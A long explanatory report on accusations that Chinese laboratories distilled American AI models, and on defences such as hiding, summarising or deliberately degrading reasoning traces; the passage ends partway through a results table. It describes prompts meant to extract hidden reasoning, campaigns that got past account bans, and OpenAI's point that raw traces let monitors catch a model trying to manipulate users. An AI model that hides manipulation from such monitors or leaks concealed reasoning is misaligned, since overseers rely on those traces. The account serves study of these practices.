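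The final answers from o1 were also visible, and RL needs only a final answer to score an attempt, so a laboratory could have used o1 to answer problems that lacked answers. This would have helped, but probably not much in mathematics, because DeepSeek says its 26,000 mathematics questions were exam and competition problems, which usually come with answers. A more elaborate approach would be to have another model expand o1's short visible solutions into long traces, or to use prompts designed to make o1 output its hidden traces. Sokhansanj knew of no evidence that any distiller had obtained hidden traces.

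### What reproductions of the method show

Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the *Nature* paper, told Gibney that he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek had not trained R1 on OpenAI examples. But he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested that it was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples.

A reproduction weakens the charge considerably by showing that a laboratory could have done without OpenAI's traces, though it leaves open whether DeepSeek did. Much of the suspicion in January 2025 rested on the idea that a small Chinese company could not have matched o1 so soon, or so cheaply, by honest means. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies was still arguing in 2026 that distillation might explain how DeepSeek managed with so little hardware. Once others had obtained large gains from the same kind of training, R1's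 performance no longer needed a special explanation.

The cost figures are poor evidence. DeepSeek puts R1's training at the equivalent of $294,000, on top of about $6 million for its base model, V3-Base. OpenAI text on the web would not have reduced that $6 million, because training on 14.8 trillion tokens costs the same whoever wrote them. At most, the text made the model better for the same cost.

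Reproductions also start from an already trained base model, as DeepSeek's own RL run on Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did. If Qwen's training data also included web pages containing many of ChatGPT's answers, that run could not show what happens without them.

### Why the base model's data still matters

RL can reward a correct answer only if the model produces one. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the paper, makes this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. If every guess at a problem is wrong, he says, "there is no learning signal whatsoever". He says V3-Base already guessed fairly well, and Science News adds that OpenAI's text in the model's training data may be one reason.

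The gains from RL depend on how often the model can already solve the problems. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time, which was V3-Base's average on AIME, has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.844¹⁶) of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, the chance is about 15%, and most rounds of training on that problem teach it nothing. A base model trained on many good worked solutions can therefore gain far more from the same RL. DeepSeek agrees, saying that V3-Base had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data" and that this let it generate plausible solutions for RL to select from.

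R1-Zero's success doesn't show that its base model's training data was free of output from OpenAI's models. In response to this objection, DeepSeek applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. Its training data therefore could not have included traces from o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 7.9% and 4.6%.

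This is a good control for o1, and it shows that RL can bring out longer reasoning in a model that has never seen o1's. But DeepSeek overstates the result when it says the choice ensured that the model had seen no reasoning traces at all. GPT-4 had been writing step-by-step solutions for more than a year by then, and people had posted many of them online. The score of 22.3% is also far below R1-Zero's 77.9%, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from a larger model and how much from better data.

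Elsewhere in the supplement, DeepSeek reports that its early attempts at RL on a model with 7 billion weights brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and concludes that the method needs a large model. Yet Qwen2-Math-7B is the same size and did improve. The obvious difference is that Alibaba had trained Qwen2-Math specifically on mathematics, which suggests that a base model's training data can matter as much as its size. DeepSeek gives too little detail about the failed runs to be sure.

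### Three versions of the claim

People who say that DeepSeek "copied OpenAI" may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

DeepSeek's training data almost certainly included some OpenAI text, because DeepSeek says it did. This is the least damaging version of the allegation, since most developers who train on recent web pages also have OpenAI text in their data.

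DeepSeek probably did deliberately collect OpenAI's outputs in 2025. OpenAI made specific statements to Congress about activity on its own servers, and Anthropic has reported similar activity on its platform. US agencies made the same general accusation in September 2026 (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). China's Ministry of Commerce called it groundless (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). By October, the dispute had moved on to allegations about a much newer OpenAI model (IBTimes UK, 2026, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*).

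OpenAI and Anthropic watched different systems, so their reports support each other to some extent. But both companies compete with DeepSeek and want the US government to act against it, and outsiders cannot check their records. For the months before R1's release, which matter most for the original accusation, the public evidence consists of Bloomberg's unnamed sources and OpenAI's unexplained statements. It is plausible but unproven that DeepSeek deliberately collected OpenAI's outputs in that period.

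R1 is unlikely to have learned to reason by imitating o1's traces, which is the most direct way its reasoning could depend on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI hid those traces, R1-Zero reached nearly the same AIME score without imitating any, and other laboratories have succeeded with the same kind of training. Style comparisons and statistical tests on R1 itself are separate evidence, but they would have to be strong to change this conclusion.

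OpenAI's text may still have helped indirectly, by making V3-Base better at guessing answers and so giving RL more correct answers to reinforce. The share of such text need not have been large. If three in every ten thousand training tokens came from OpenAI's models, V3-Base would have been trained on about 4.4 billion of them, roughly as many as in the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek later used for fine-tuning. DeepSeek gives no figure for the actual share. To measure the effect, someone would have to train V3-Base again without that text and repeat the RL, which would cost about $6 million by DeepSeek's accounts.

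## Access records: what providers and US agencies published in 2026

OpenAI based its accusation against DeepSeek on records of who used its servers. In 2026, Anthropic and Google described similar records of their own and gave figures. In September of that year, three US agencies published a joint account that names six Chinese companies.

For each request, a provider can record the account, payment method, network address, time and model, and it can usually keep the prompt and answer. As with OpenAI's letter, the provider has to infer who sent the request and whether anyone later trained a model on the answer.

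### From an account to a laboratory

A provider first has to notice that many accounts belong together. In its February statement, Anthropic said that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Prompts can also reveal a campaign. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anyone might send that once, but Anthropic says it becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

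Volume per account is less useful because the campaigns Anthropic described in February averaged about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Repetition isn't proof either, because a company that tests a new model or sorts a million customer complaints also sends similar prompts in bulk. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that rules based on behaviour can wrongly flag or wrongly clear customers who send prompts this way.

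Shared payment details can show that accounts have the same owner, but not who the owner is. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories by comparing network addresses, signs in the underlying infrastructure and request metadata (the information that accompanies a prompt). In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic says the metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. For MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory, it checked the timing of the traffic against the company's public product plans. It also says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

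The links to named staff are the strongest of this evidence, since an unrelated reseller would have little reason to produce them, but Anthropic doesn't say which details matched. The quick move to a new model is weak evidence of who was behind the accounts, because anyone buying the best available answers would do the same.

Resellers make attribution harder because one network of accounts can carry requests from many customers. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes accounts used by Alibaba that also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore has to attribute individual requests, not just accounts, to avoid blaming one laboratory for another's traffic.

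### The figures from February and June

In February Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 (less than 1% of the total) to DeepSeek. It didn't say when the exchanges took place.

In some exchanges, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, so that it served as the scorer in RL, but without dates nobody can connect these exchanges to R1's second RL stage. In others, DeepSeek asked for politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to use these answers to train its own models to avoid censored subjects. That's a reasonable guess, though any company running a chatbot in China would have a use for such answers.

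On February 12, the date of OpenAI's letter to Congress, Google Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which describes one campaign of over 100,000 prompts. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

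Google named no laboratory and did not single out China. It attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, and said the state-backed hacking groups it tracks made no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025. Its account may differ from Anthropic's partly because the two companies define the activity differently. Google's "researchers" could include a university group that trains a small model on Gemini's answers, while Anthropic uses "illicit distillation" only for covert, industrial-scale campaigns.

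Anthropic gave its next figures in a letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*, the company accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, an average of about 640,000 a day.

### The September figures

By September, Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers. It said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since its first disclosure, and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals, assuming that "between May and July" means all 92 days.

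| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges (more than) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (GLM) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

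DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate is more than three times as high. Alibaba's total covers some of the same period as the June letter, so the two shouldn't be added together. It is unclear why DeepSeek's count rose from 150,000 exchanges in the February statement to 12.1 million in the new total, which covers two weeks. DeepSeek may have collected far more, Anthropic may have become better at recognising its traffic, or the new total may include kinds of request that the old one did not.

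An exchange is also not the same as a training example, since a coding agent can send dozens of requests to finish one task. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, accounted for over 3 million exchanges in ten days in June, and Anthropic says Zhipu used most of them to clean up text it had already collected.

Some of Anthropic's claims concern what happened after the text left its servers. It says that Alibaba turned Claude's answers into SFT data and used them to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It doesn't explain how it knows, but it may have learned this from the laboratories' use of Claude for programming. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline and then launch and monitor training runs, and Alibaba had Claude help build its infrastructure for developing models. A developer who asks Claude to fix a training script has to show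 it the script, which may name both the dataset and the model being trained. Logs of such sessions would be much better evidence of distillation than a count of requests, and nearly as good as the training records that a court could demand.

Access records can also reveal uses of a teacher that leave little or no trace in the student. Anthropic says Zhipu had Claude score and filter training data and judge other models' answers. In a separate campaign on cybersecurity problems, Zhipu took solutions from another American company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Someone testing the finished GLM model might find signs of the other company's model but none of Claude.

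Anthropic wrote in February that it was publishing "to make the evidence available", but it published descriptions and totals, not the records behind them. In the same statement, it used the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips. It also admits that laboratories got past its account bans and that some obtained reasoning traces it had meant to hide. These admissions are easier to believe because they embarrass the company. If laboratories did obtain hidden traces, Sokhansanj's observation in July that there was no evidence of this is out of date.

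### Customers who received Claude's answers

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as the work of their own models. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It says DeepSeek relayed requests from selected customers who were using its models through other companies' coding tools, and that both companies also saved exchanges for training.

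Anthropic can see the requests it receives but not what a Kimi user sees on screen. The content of the requests supports its case. One came from an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company and contained internal code and working login credentials, which a laboratory inventing prompts for a training set would have no reason to include. But a reseller's customer might send them, so the accusation depends on showing that the engineer had asked for Kimi and not Claude. Anthropic could have tested this by sending Kimi a distinctive question and checking Claude's logs for it a moment later, but it doesn't say whether it did.

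If the claim is right, it complicates comparisons of models through their public services. A tester might send a question to Kimi, receive an answer from Claude, and take the resemblance as evidence that Kimi was trained on Claude. 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, points out that judging Kimi's own abilities requires knowing which model carried out the task. An investigator can avoid this problem by running the model's weights directly, if the developer has published them.

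The phone maker Xiaomi allegedly answered customers with its own model, then replayed their conversations to Claude to generate training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered and then extended a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model in order to collect sessions from developers abroad. Its evidence is that most of the traffic to Claude began just as the trial was ending. The timing fits that suspicion, but free trials are common, and Xiaomi may have thought of using the sessions only after it had them.

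### Transcripts for sale

A laboratory can also buy Claude's answers from others instead of querying Claude itself. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from applications and routing services that logged their users' conversations. Operators of proxy services also save and sell such conversations, often without the users' knowledge.

In these cases Anthropic's records show only the original exchange with a user who may have been doing ordinary work, and the buyer doesn't appear in them. Anthropic's totals could therefore greatly understate how much of Claude's text reached the laboratories, and a laboratory with no suspicious accounts might still have trained on that text.

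According to Anthropic, MiniMax went further and set up a proxy service through a shell company that hides its connection to MiniMax. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax built it to harvest conversations. This is plausible, but reselling access can also be profitable by itself. A company reselling Claude where Anthropic forbids it would have reason to hide its name whether or not it kept the conversations.

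### The joint advisory and the word "core"

The US government had been making similar charges for months. In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, had warned that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. On September 8, two days before Anthropic's report, the National Security Agency (NSA), the federal civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the FBI published the government's most detailed account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

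The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They say the scale and sophistication of the campaigns indicate that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI development strategy.

Scale alone can't support that conclusion. Billions of tokens are plenty for fine-tuning, but even 10 billion would be less than a tenth of 1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3-Base. Calling distillation the core of the whole strategy requires knowing how good the models would have been without it, and the agencies offer no comparison.

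The agencies also say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness." SecureWorld notes that the agencies present this as an inference and give no direct evidence of state direction.

It is unclear how far the advisory confirms the providers' earlier claims. It repeats Anthropic's February account of MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours. But it also lists GPT, Gemini and Grok models, whose traffic Anthropic can't see, so the agencies must have had other sources.

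The government's and Anthropic's accounts don't quite match on which Claude models were targeted. In July, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model on general release (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The agencies likewise say that Moonshot used "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. In its own report, Anthropic describes the campaigns as aimed at its Opus models. It mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, but the only laboratory it describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which it says gave up.

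The list of Moonshot's sources also includes gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI released that model's weights under a permissive licence, so training on its outputs is not the offence the advisory is about.

### Dates that do not fit

The advisory's claims about DeepSeek have a more serious problem, because the dates don't fit. NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so none of them can have helped train the original R1 or V3. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini", if the agencies mean GPT-4o mini, existed in time.

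DeepSeek kept using the same names for later versions, which explains part of this. It released an updated V3 in March 2025, an updated R1 in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Claude 3.7 could have contributed to the May version of R1, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed to V3.2. If they did, the period the agencies gave is wrong, because three of the twelve models did not exist until August or September. The agencies also describe R1 as "released in early 2025", which can only mean the original version.

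Most likely, someone combined records from a longer period under one heading. This drafting error wouldn't make the records false, but it means readers can't tell which American model supposedly contributed to which version. SecureWorld's article questions other parts of the advisory but repeats the list without commenting on the dates.

The list is therefore almost useless as evidence about the original R1. It doesn't include OpenAI's o1, the model whose reasoning people first suspected DeepSeek of copying. The agencies' only other evidence is their general statement that DeepSeek was running a campaign by late 2024, which agrees with Bloomberg's earlier report about Microsoft but gives no more detail.

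The dates also weaken the agencies' argument about cost. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. That figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on the original V3, and nearly all the listed models appeared too late to have supplied any of V3's data.

### Replies from China

China's Foreign Ministry responded the day after the advisory. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said she had not read the reports and credited the country's progress in AI to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026).

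The Commerce Ministry responded more fully on the same day, calling the accusations groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. It said some of those companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry also promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

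The ministry mainly defended the practice rather than disputing the facts, and it did not say that the companies had avoided using American models. Its charge of double standards has some merit, given Musk's admission about xAI. The comparison with Americans who distil Chinese models is weaker, at least for R1, because its licence allows distillation.

Anthropic's September figures came out a day later, on September 10, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), so neither ministry was responding to them. Moonshot declined to comment on the figures to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not reply to a request sent outside office hours, according to 林. This isn't an admission, since companies facing possible sanctions often stay silent, but Moonshot could easily have denied relaying customers' requests to Claude if it had never done so.

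### How much the exchanges could have taught

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by SCSP, an American think tank concerned with technological competition, cautions that the providers' counts are allegations that nobody has independently verified. Even if the counts are exactly right, using them to estimate the effect on a student model takes a good deal of guesswork.

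If Claude's answers in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, which is only an assumption, Alibaba would have collected about 151 billion tokens, or 1% of the amount DeepSeek used to train V3-Base. It would probably have discarded most of them. s1 obtained 1,000 examples from about 59,000 requests. At that rate, Alibaba would have kept about 2.6 million examples, more than three times the number DeepSeek used to train its distilled student models, and the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have left about 2,500. That could be enough to teach a narrow skill, but it is unlikely to have mattered much to DeepSeek, which already had a strong reasoning model of its own to supply examples.

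Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than the laboratories harvested, but it gives no results. If this is right, the volumes were large enough to help. How much they helped also depends on the laboratory's other training data and on whether later RL would have produced the same ability anyway.

SCSP uses an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 tests. On SCSP's approximate reading, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the catching up therefore came before any of the campaigns for which Anthropic has published dated totals. But Chinese laboratories could have collected outputs earlier without anyone counting them, and SCSP says that benchmark scores can't separate the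 laboratories' own progress from gains due to distillation.

Alibaba could measure how much Claude's answers affected a Qwen model by training the same model with and without them and comparing the results. Anthropic can't measure this from its logs, which at best show that Alibaba obtained the answers and, where its engineers also gave Claude their training code, how the engineers intended to use them.

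## Hiding or altering the reasoning trace to prevent copying

A provider that wants to stop distillation can withhold the reasoning trace or alter it so that a student model learns badly from it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now withhold the full trace from their API customers. Researchers have tried altering the trace in experiments on small models, with mixed results.

### Why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning

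OpenAI released o1 on September 12, 2024. In its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company said the model owed its ability to reinforcement learning, which taught it to use its chain of thought productively. OpenAI kept that chain of thought from customers, and Willison quotes its explanation in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

OpenAI's first reason for hiding the trace was safety. It hoped to read the trace for warning signs, such as a model trying to manipulate the user. This requires the model to write freely, so OpenAI could not train the trace to follow its policies or to please anyone. Without that training, the trace may contain things the company doesn't want users to read. OpenAI also said it had weighed user experience and competitive advantage.

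The safety argument is a good reason not to train the model to shape its trace. It also partly supports hiding the trace, because a company whose customers read the raw trace would be under pressure to train the model to make it presentable, and the model might then leave out what a monitor needs to see. But OpenAI could have monitored a trace it hadn't shaped and still shown it to researchers who had agreed to read unfiltered text. Competitive advantage explains the wider secrecy better, since anyone who can read a trace can train a model on it. OpenAI didn't say how much weight it gave each reason.

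A few months later, s1 showed with its small set of Gemini traces that the commercial worry was well founded.

### From full traces to summaries

Google's API returned full reasoning traces when the s1 team used it, but Google has since stopped providing them. Javaheri and colleagues found in September 2026 that the GPT, Claude and Gemini APIs all return a summary of the reasoning, followed by the unaltered final answer. Of the three models they queried, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the shortest summaries and GPT-5 mini the longest.

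The full trace stays on the provider's servers, whereas anyone who runs an open-weight model such as R1 can read every token. Outside researchers who want to study complete traces are therefore largely limited to open-weight models, regardless of which models the public uses.

### What customers and researchers lose

Willison complains that OpenAI bills customers for reasoning tokens it doesn't let them see. These can make up most of the bill, since a model may reason for thousands of tokens before giving a one-line answer.

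Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that summarising a trace can also introduce false statements and obscure important steps. Suppose a model works out a drug dose in two ways, gets different results, and picks one without resolving the difference. A summary might describe only the chosen calculation and leave out the discrepancy, which is what a doctor most needs to know.

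The loss is greater for safety researchers. If OpenAI is right that a trace can show a model trying to manipulate someone, outsiders have a strong reason to read it, and a summary is a poor substitute because the provider controls what goes into it. Investigators of suspected distillation also lose text they could have compared with the student model's output.

Providers have reasonable grounds for hiding reasoning traces from the general public. One is OpenAI's argument about monitoring. Another comes from a report, cited by Javaheri and colleagues, that summaries keep models from leaking passwords and API keys memorised in training. Neither is a strong reason to withhold the traces from a small number of vetted researchers, who could read them under a confidentiality agreement.

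### How antidistillation sampling works

A provider could avoid these drawbacks if it could publish a trace that is useful to readers but doesn't help train a student model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by changing how the teacher model picks its tokens. At most positions several tokens would be acceptable, so the teacher can favor those that make worse training data.

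The provider doesn't know which student will train on the text, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy student, as a stand-in. It measures the proxy's loss ℓ on a set of mathematics problems and computes the gradient g of that loss with respect to the proxy's weights θ. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest, making the proxy worse at mathematics. The provider then saves a second copy of the proxy with its weights moved a tiny distance ε in that direction. It does this only once, before the teacher answers any queries.

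While the teacher writes, both copies of the proxy read the text so far. For every candidate token x, the provider compares the probabilities that the two copies give it:

Δ(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] / ε

Δ(x) is positive when the worsened copy assigns the token a higher probability than the original does. Training on such a token should move a student in the same harmful direction. Training on x changes the weights along the gradient of log p(x), so its effect on the mathematics loss is proportional to the inner product of that gradient with g. The same inner product gives the change in log p(x) when the weights move along g, which is what the formula measures. One comparison of the two models therefore scores every token in the vocabulary, and the provider doesn't have to train the proxy on each token separately.

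The teacher then picks token x with a probability proportional to

exp( log p_T(x)/τ + λΔ(x) )

where p_T is the teacher's own probability and τ is the temperature. The number λ sets the strength of the adjustment, which Savani and colleagues call a penalty, and at λ = 0 the teacher writes normally. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the teacher gives "so" 60%, "but" 30% and everything else 10%. If λΔ is 1 for "but" and 0 for the others, the chance of "but" rises to about 54% and that of "so" falls to about 40%. Either word may read naturally, and the small harms add up over thousands of tokens.

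### What it costs the teacher

Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights as the teacher. The proxy was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model, each with about 3 billion weights, so the method had to work on a student from a different family. They compared the method with raising the temperature, which makes any model's text more random. Raising the temperature brought the student below its accuracy before distillation only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%, while antidistillation sampling did so with the teacher still at about 70%.

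That is a large improvement, but much of the damage to the trace doesn't show up in the accuracy figure. One published example, from a setting where the teacher scored 70.8%, asks how much a painter earned this month. The trace repeats the word "fiber" several times and includes a statement that the model is not designed to help with sales calculations, and then the model solves the problem correctly. The answer counts as correct on a benchmark, but a customer would learn more from a summary than from this trace.

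Hartman and colleagues measured the same problem on MATH, a set of competition math questions. At one fairly strong setting, 41% of the tokens in the altered traces were repetition, and the teacher's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 36.3%. A student may learn little from such text simply because the teacher's output got worse.

The method is also slow. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method took 89.2 seconds to generate a batch of responses, compared with 25.8 seconds for the unprotected teacher, and used about twice as much memory. The overhead would be proportionally smaller for a frontier model with the same small proxy, but a small proxy might not predict well how a much larger student learns.

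### Rewriting the finished trace

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (February 2026), Ma, Yeoh and colleagues had a second model rewrite each trace after the teacher had finished it, without changing how the teacher chose tokens. They instructed the second model to make the trace less useful for training while keeping the answer correct. To find good instructions, they had a language model propose many versions, trained proxy students on the rewritten traces, and gave it feedback on how far each version had lowered the students' accuracy.

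Training on the rewritten traces reduced student accuracy by up to 61.3% compared with training on the originals. Students scored below 20% on both MATH and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Dao and colleagues report that Llama-3.2-3B, one of the students in both studies, scored 43.5% on a slightly different version of GSM8K before any distillation. Training on the rewritten traces therefore seems to have been worse than no distillation.

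The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH. But the teacher had only 7 billion weights, and the rewriter, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, corrected its mistakes. A provider protecting its best model has no better model to do the rewriting, and a weaker one might add mistakes. The provider would also have to pay to run a second model on every response.

Ma and colleagues judged the protected teacher mainly by its answers, which is weak evidence of whether the rewritten reasoning would help a reader. They also tested whether a distiller could undo the protection by paraphrasing the traces, but this made the student even worse. Their paraphrasing tool dates from 2021 and tended to destroy the structure of the reasoning, so a distiller with a modern model might do better. They did not test any students after reinforcement learning.

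### Deleting the sentences that matter most

A distiller can also spot garbled text and throw it away. In work first posted in April 2026, Hartman and colleagues tried to make the damage harder to notice by deleting only a few influential sentences.

The method chooses which sentences to delete using the teacher's attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Some heads repeatedly attend to the same few sentences from much earlier in the trace. A sentence scores highly if these heads attend to it from several sentences later. The method first deletes high-scoring sentences that express uncertainty, then those that make plans, then those that check earlier work. It never deletes the problem statement or the final answer, so the teacher's measured accuracy can't change.

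Hartman and colleagues justify their choice of sentences by comparing how a teacher and a student ranked the sentences of the same traces. On MATH, the correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after it. They conclude that the sentences important to the teacher become important to the student. But the rise is small, and most of the agreement existed before distillation. Deleting random sentences hurt a student much less than deleting the chosen ones, which is better evidence for their choice.

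Deletion lowered the accuracy of some students on MATH but had no effect on scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects. It also didn't lower the MATH accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama student, perhaps because that student scored so poorly to begin with.

Deleting sentences also makes the traces worse for readers. A language model rated the traces for overall quality from 1 to 5. On MATH, the rating fell from 4.62 to 4.05 with up to 10 sentences deleted and to 2.56 with up to 30. On GSM8K, where traces are shorter, it fell from 4.89 to 3.12 with up to 10 deleted. Because the deleted sentences are the ones in which the model expresses doubt about its own reasoning, the remaining trace could look more confident than the original.

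Whether the deletions are hard to detect depends on the measure. The edited traces usually stayed closer to the originals in wording than those from antidistillation sampling. But they were less predictable to a language model, by a factor of 2.75 on MATH at the highest setting, while the factor for antidistillation sampling never exceeded 1.07. When a simulated distiller selected among several responses to each question, the MATH score of a student trained on text from antidistillation sampling rose from 7.9% to 11.0%. The score of a student trained on traces with deletions stayed at about 11.9%. Deletion was more robust to this selection but was the weaker defence, since its student still scored higher.

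### Training the defence into the model

In October 2026, Dao and colleagues did this work in an earlier round of training instead of while the teacher was writing. They attached an adapter, a small trainable component, to the teacher's final layer and left the rest of the teacher unchanged. During the adapter's training, they adjusted a proxy student slightly to make it worse at imitating the teacher. They then trained the adapter to shift the teacher's probabilities towards the worsened proxy's 50 most likely tokens. Other terms in the training objective kept the output close to the teacher's normal writing.

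Once trained, the adapter needs no proxy. A batch took 31.5 seconds with the adapter, compared with 25.8 for the unprotected teacher. The provider can also adjust the adapter's strength without retraining it.

The table gives GSM8K results averaged over three runs. The student is the Llama model that scored 43.5% before distillation. A language model rated the fluency of the traces from 1 to 100.

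| Method | Teacher accuracy (%) | Student accuracy (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 89.4 | 57.5 | 97.3 |
| Antidistillation sampling, mild | 89.2 | 60.5 | 96.4 |
| Adapter, mild | 89.4 | 56.1 | 97.5 |
| Antidistillation sampling, stronger | 79.1 | 50.8 | 64.5 |
| Adapter, stronger | 79.9 | 47.7 | 87.5 |
| Antidistillation sampling, strongest | 66.3 | 40.4 | 36.6 |
| Adapter, strongest | 68.2 | 39.2 | 79.3 |

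The adapter beats antidistillation sampling in every pair, and its text is much easier to read at the stronger settings. But the mild setting is the only one that doesn't lower the teacher's score, and there the student scores 1.4 points lower than with ordinary sampling, which is within the variation between runs. At the stronger setting, the adapter removes about 70% of the student's gain from distillation, and the teacher loses 9.5 points. Removing the whole gain lowers the teacher's score by more than 20 points.

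At the stronger setting, Dao and colleagues also checked the reasoning by hand. They judged 36 of 50 traces from the adapter fully valid, compared with 31 of 50 from antidistillation sampling, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They didn't check traces from the unprotected teacher, so it's unclear how many of the faults the defences caused.

Filtering also helped the distiller here. In a single run at the adapter's strongest setting, discarding the least natural traces raised the student's accuracy from 34.2% to 44.6%, slightly above its starting level.

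### What happens after reinforcement learning

All these tests measured the student right after SFT, but a serious developer would probably continue with RL, as DeepSeek did with R1. Javaheri and colleagues tested whether antidistillation sampling still works after RL. They applied it at strengths that cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%, distilled small students from the resulting traces, and then trained the students with RL.

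The table shows average accuracy in per cent on three sets of mathematics problems. The first student is a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the second is a Llama model with 3 billion.

| Traces used for distillation | Qwen 0.5B, before RL | Qwen 0.5B, after RL | Llama 3B, before RL | Llama 3B, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Unaltered | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
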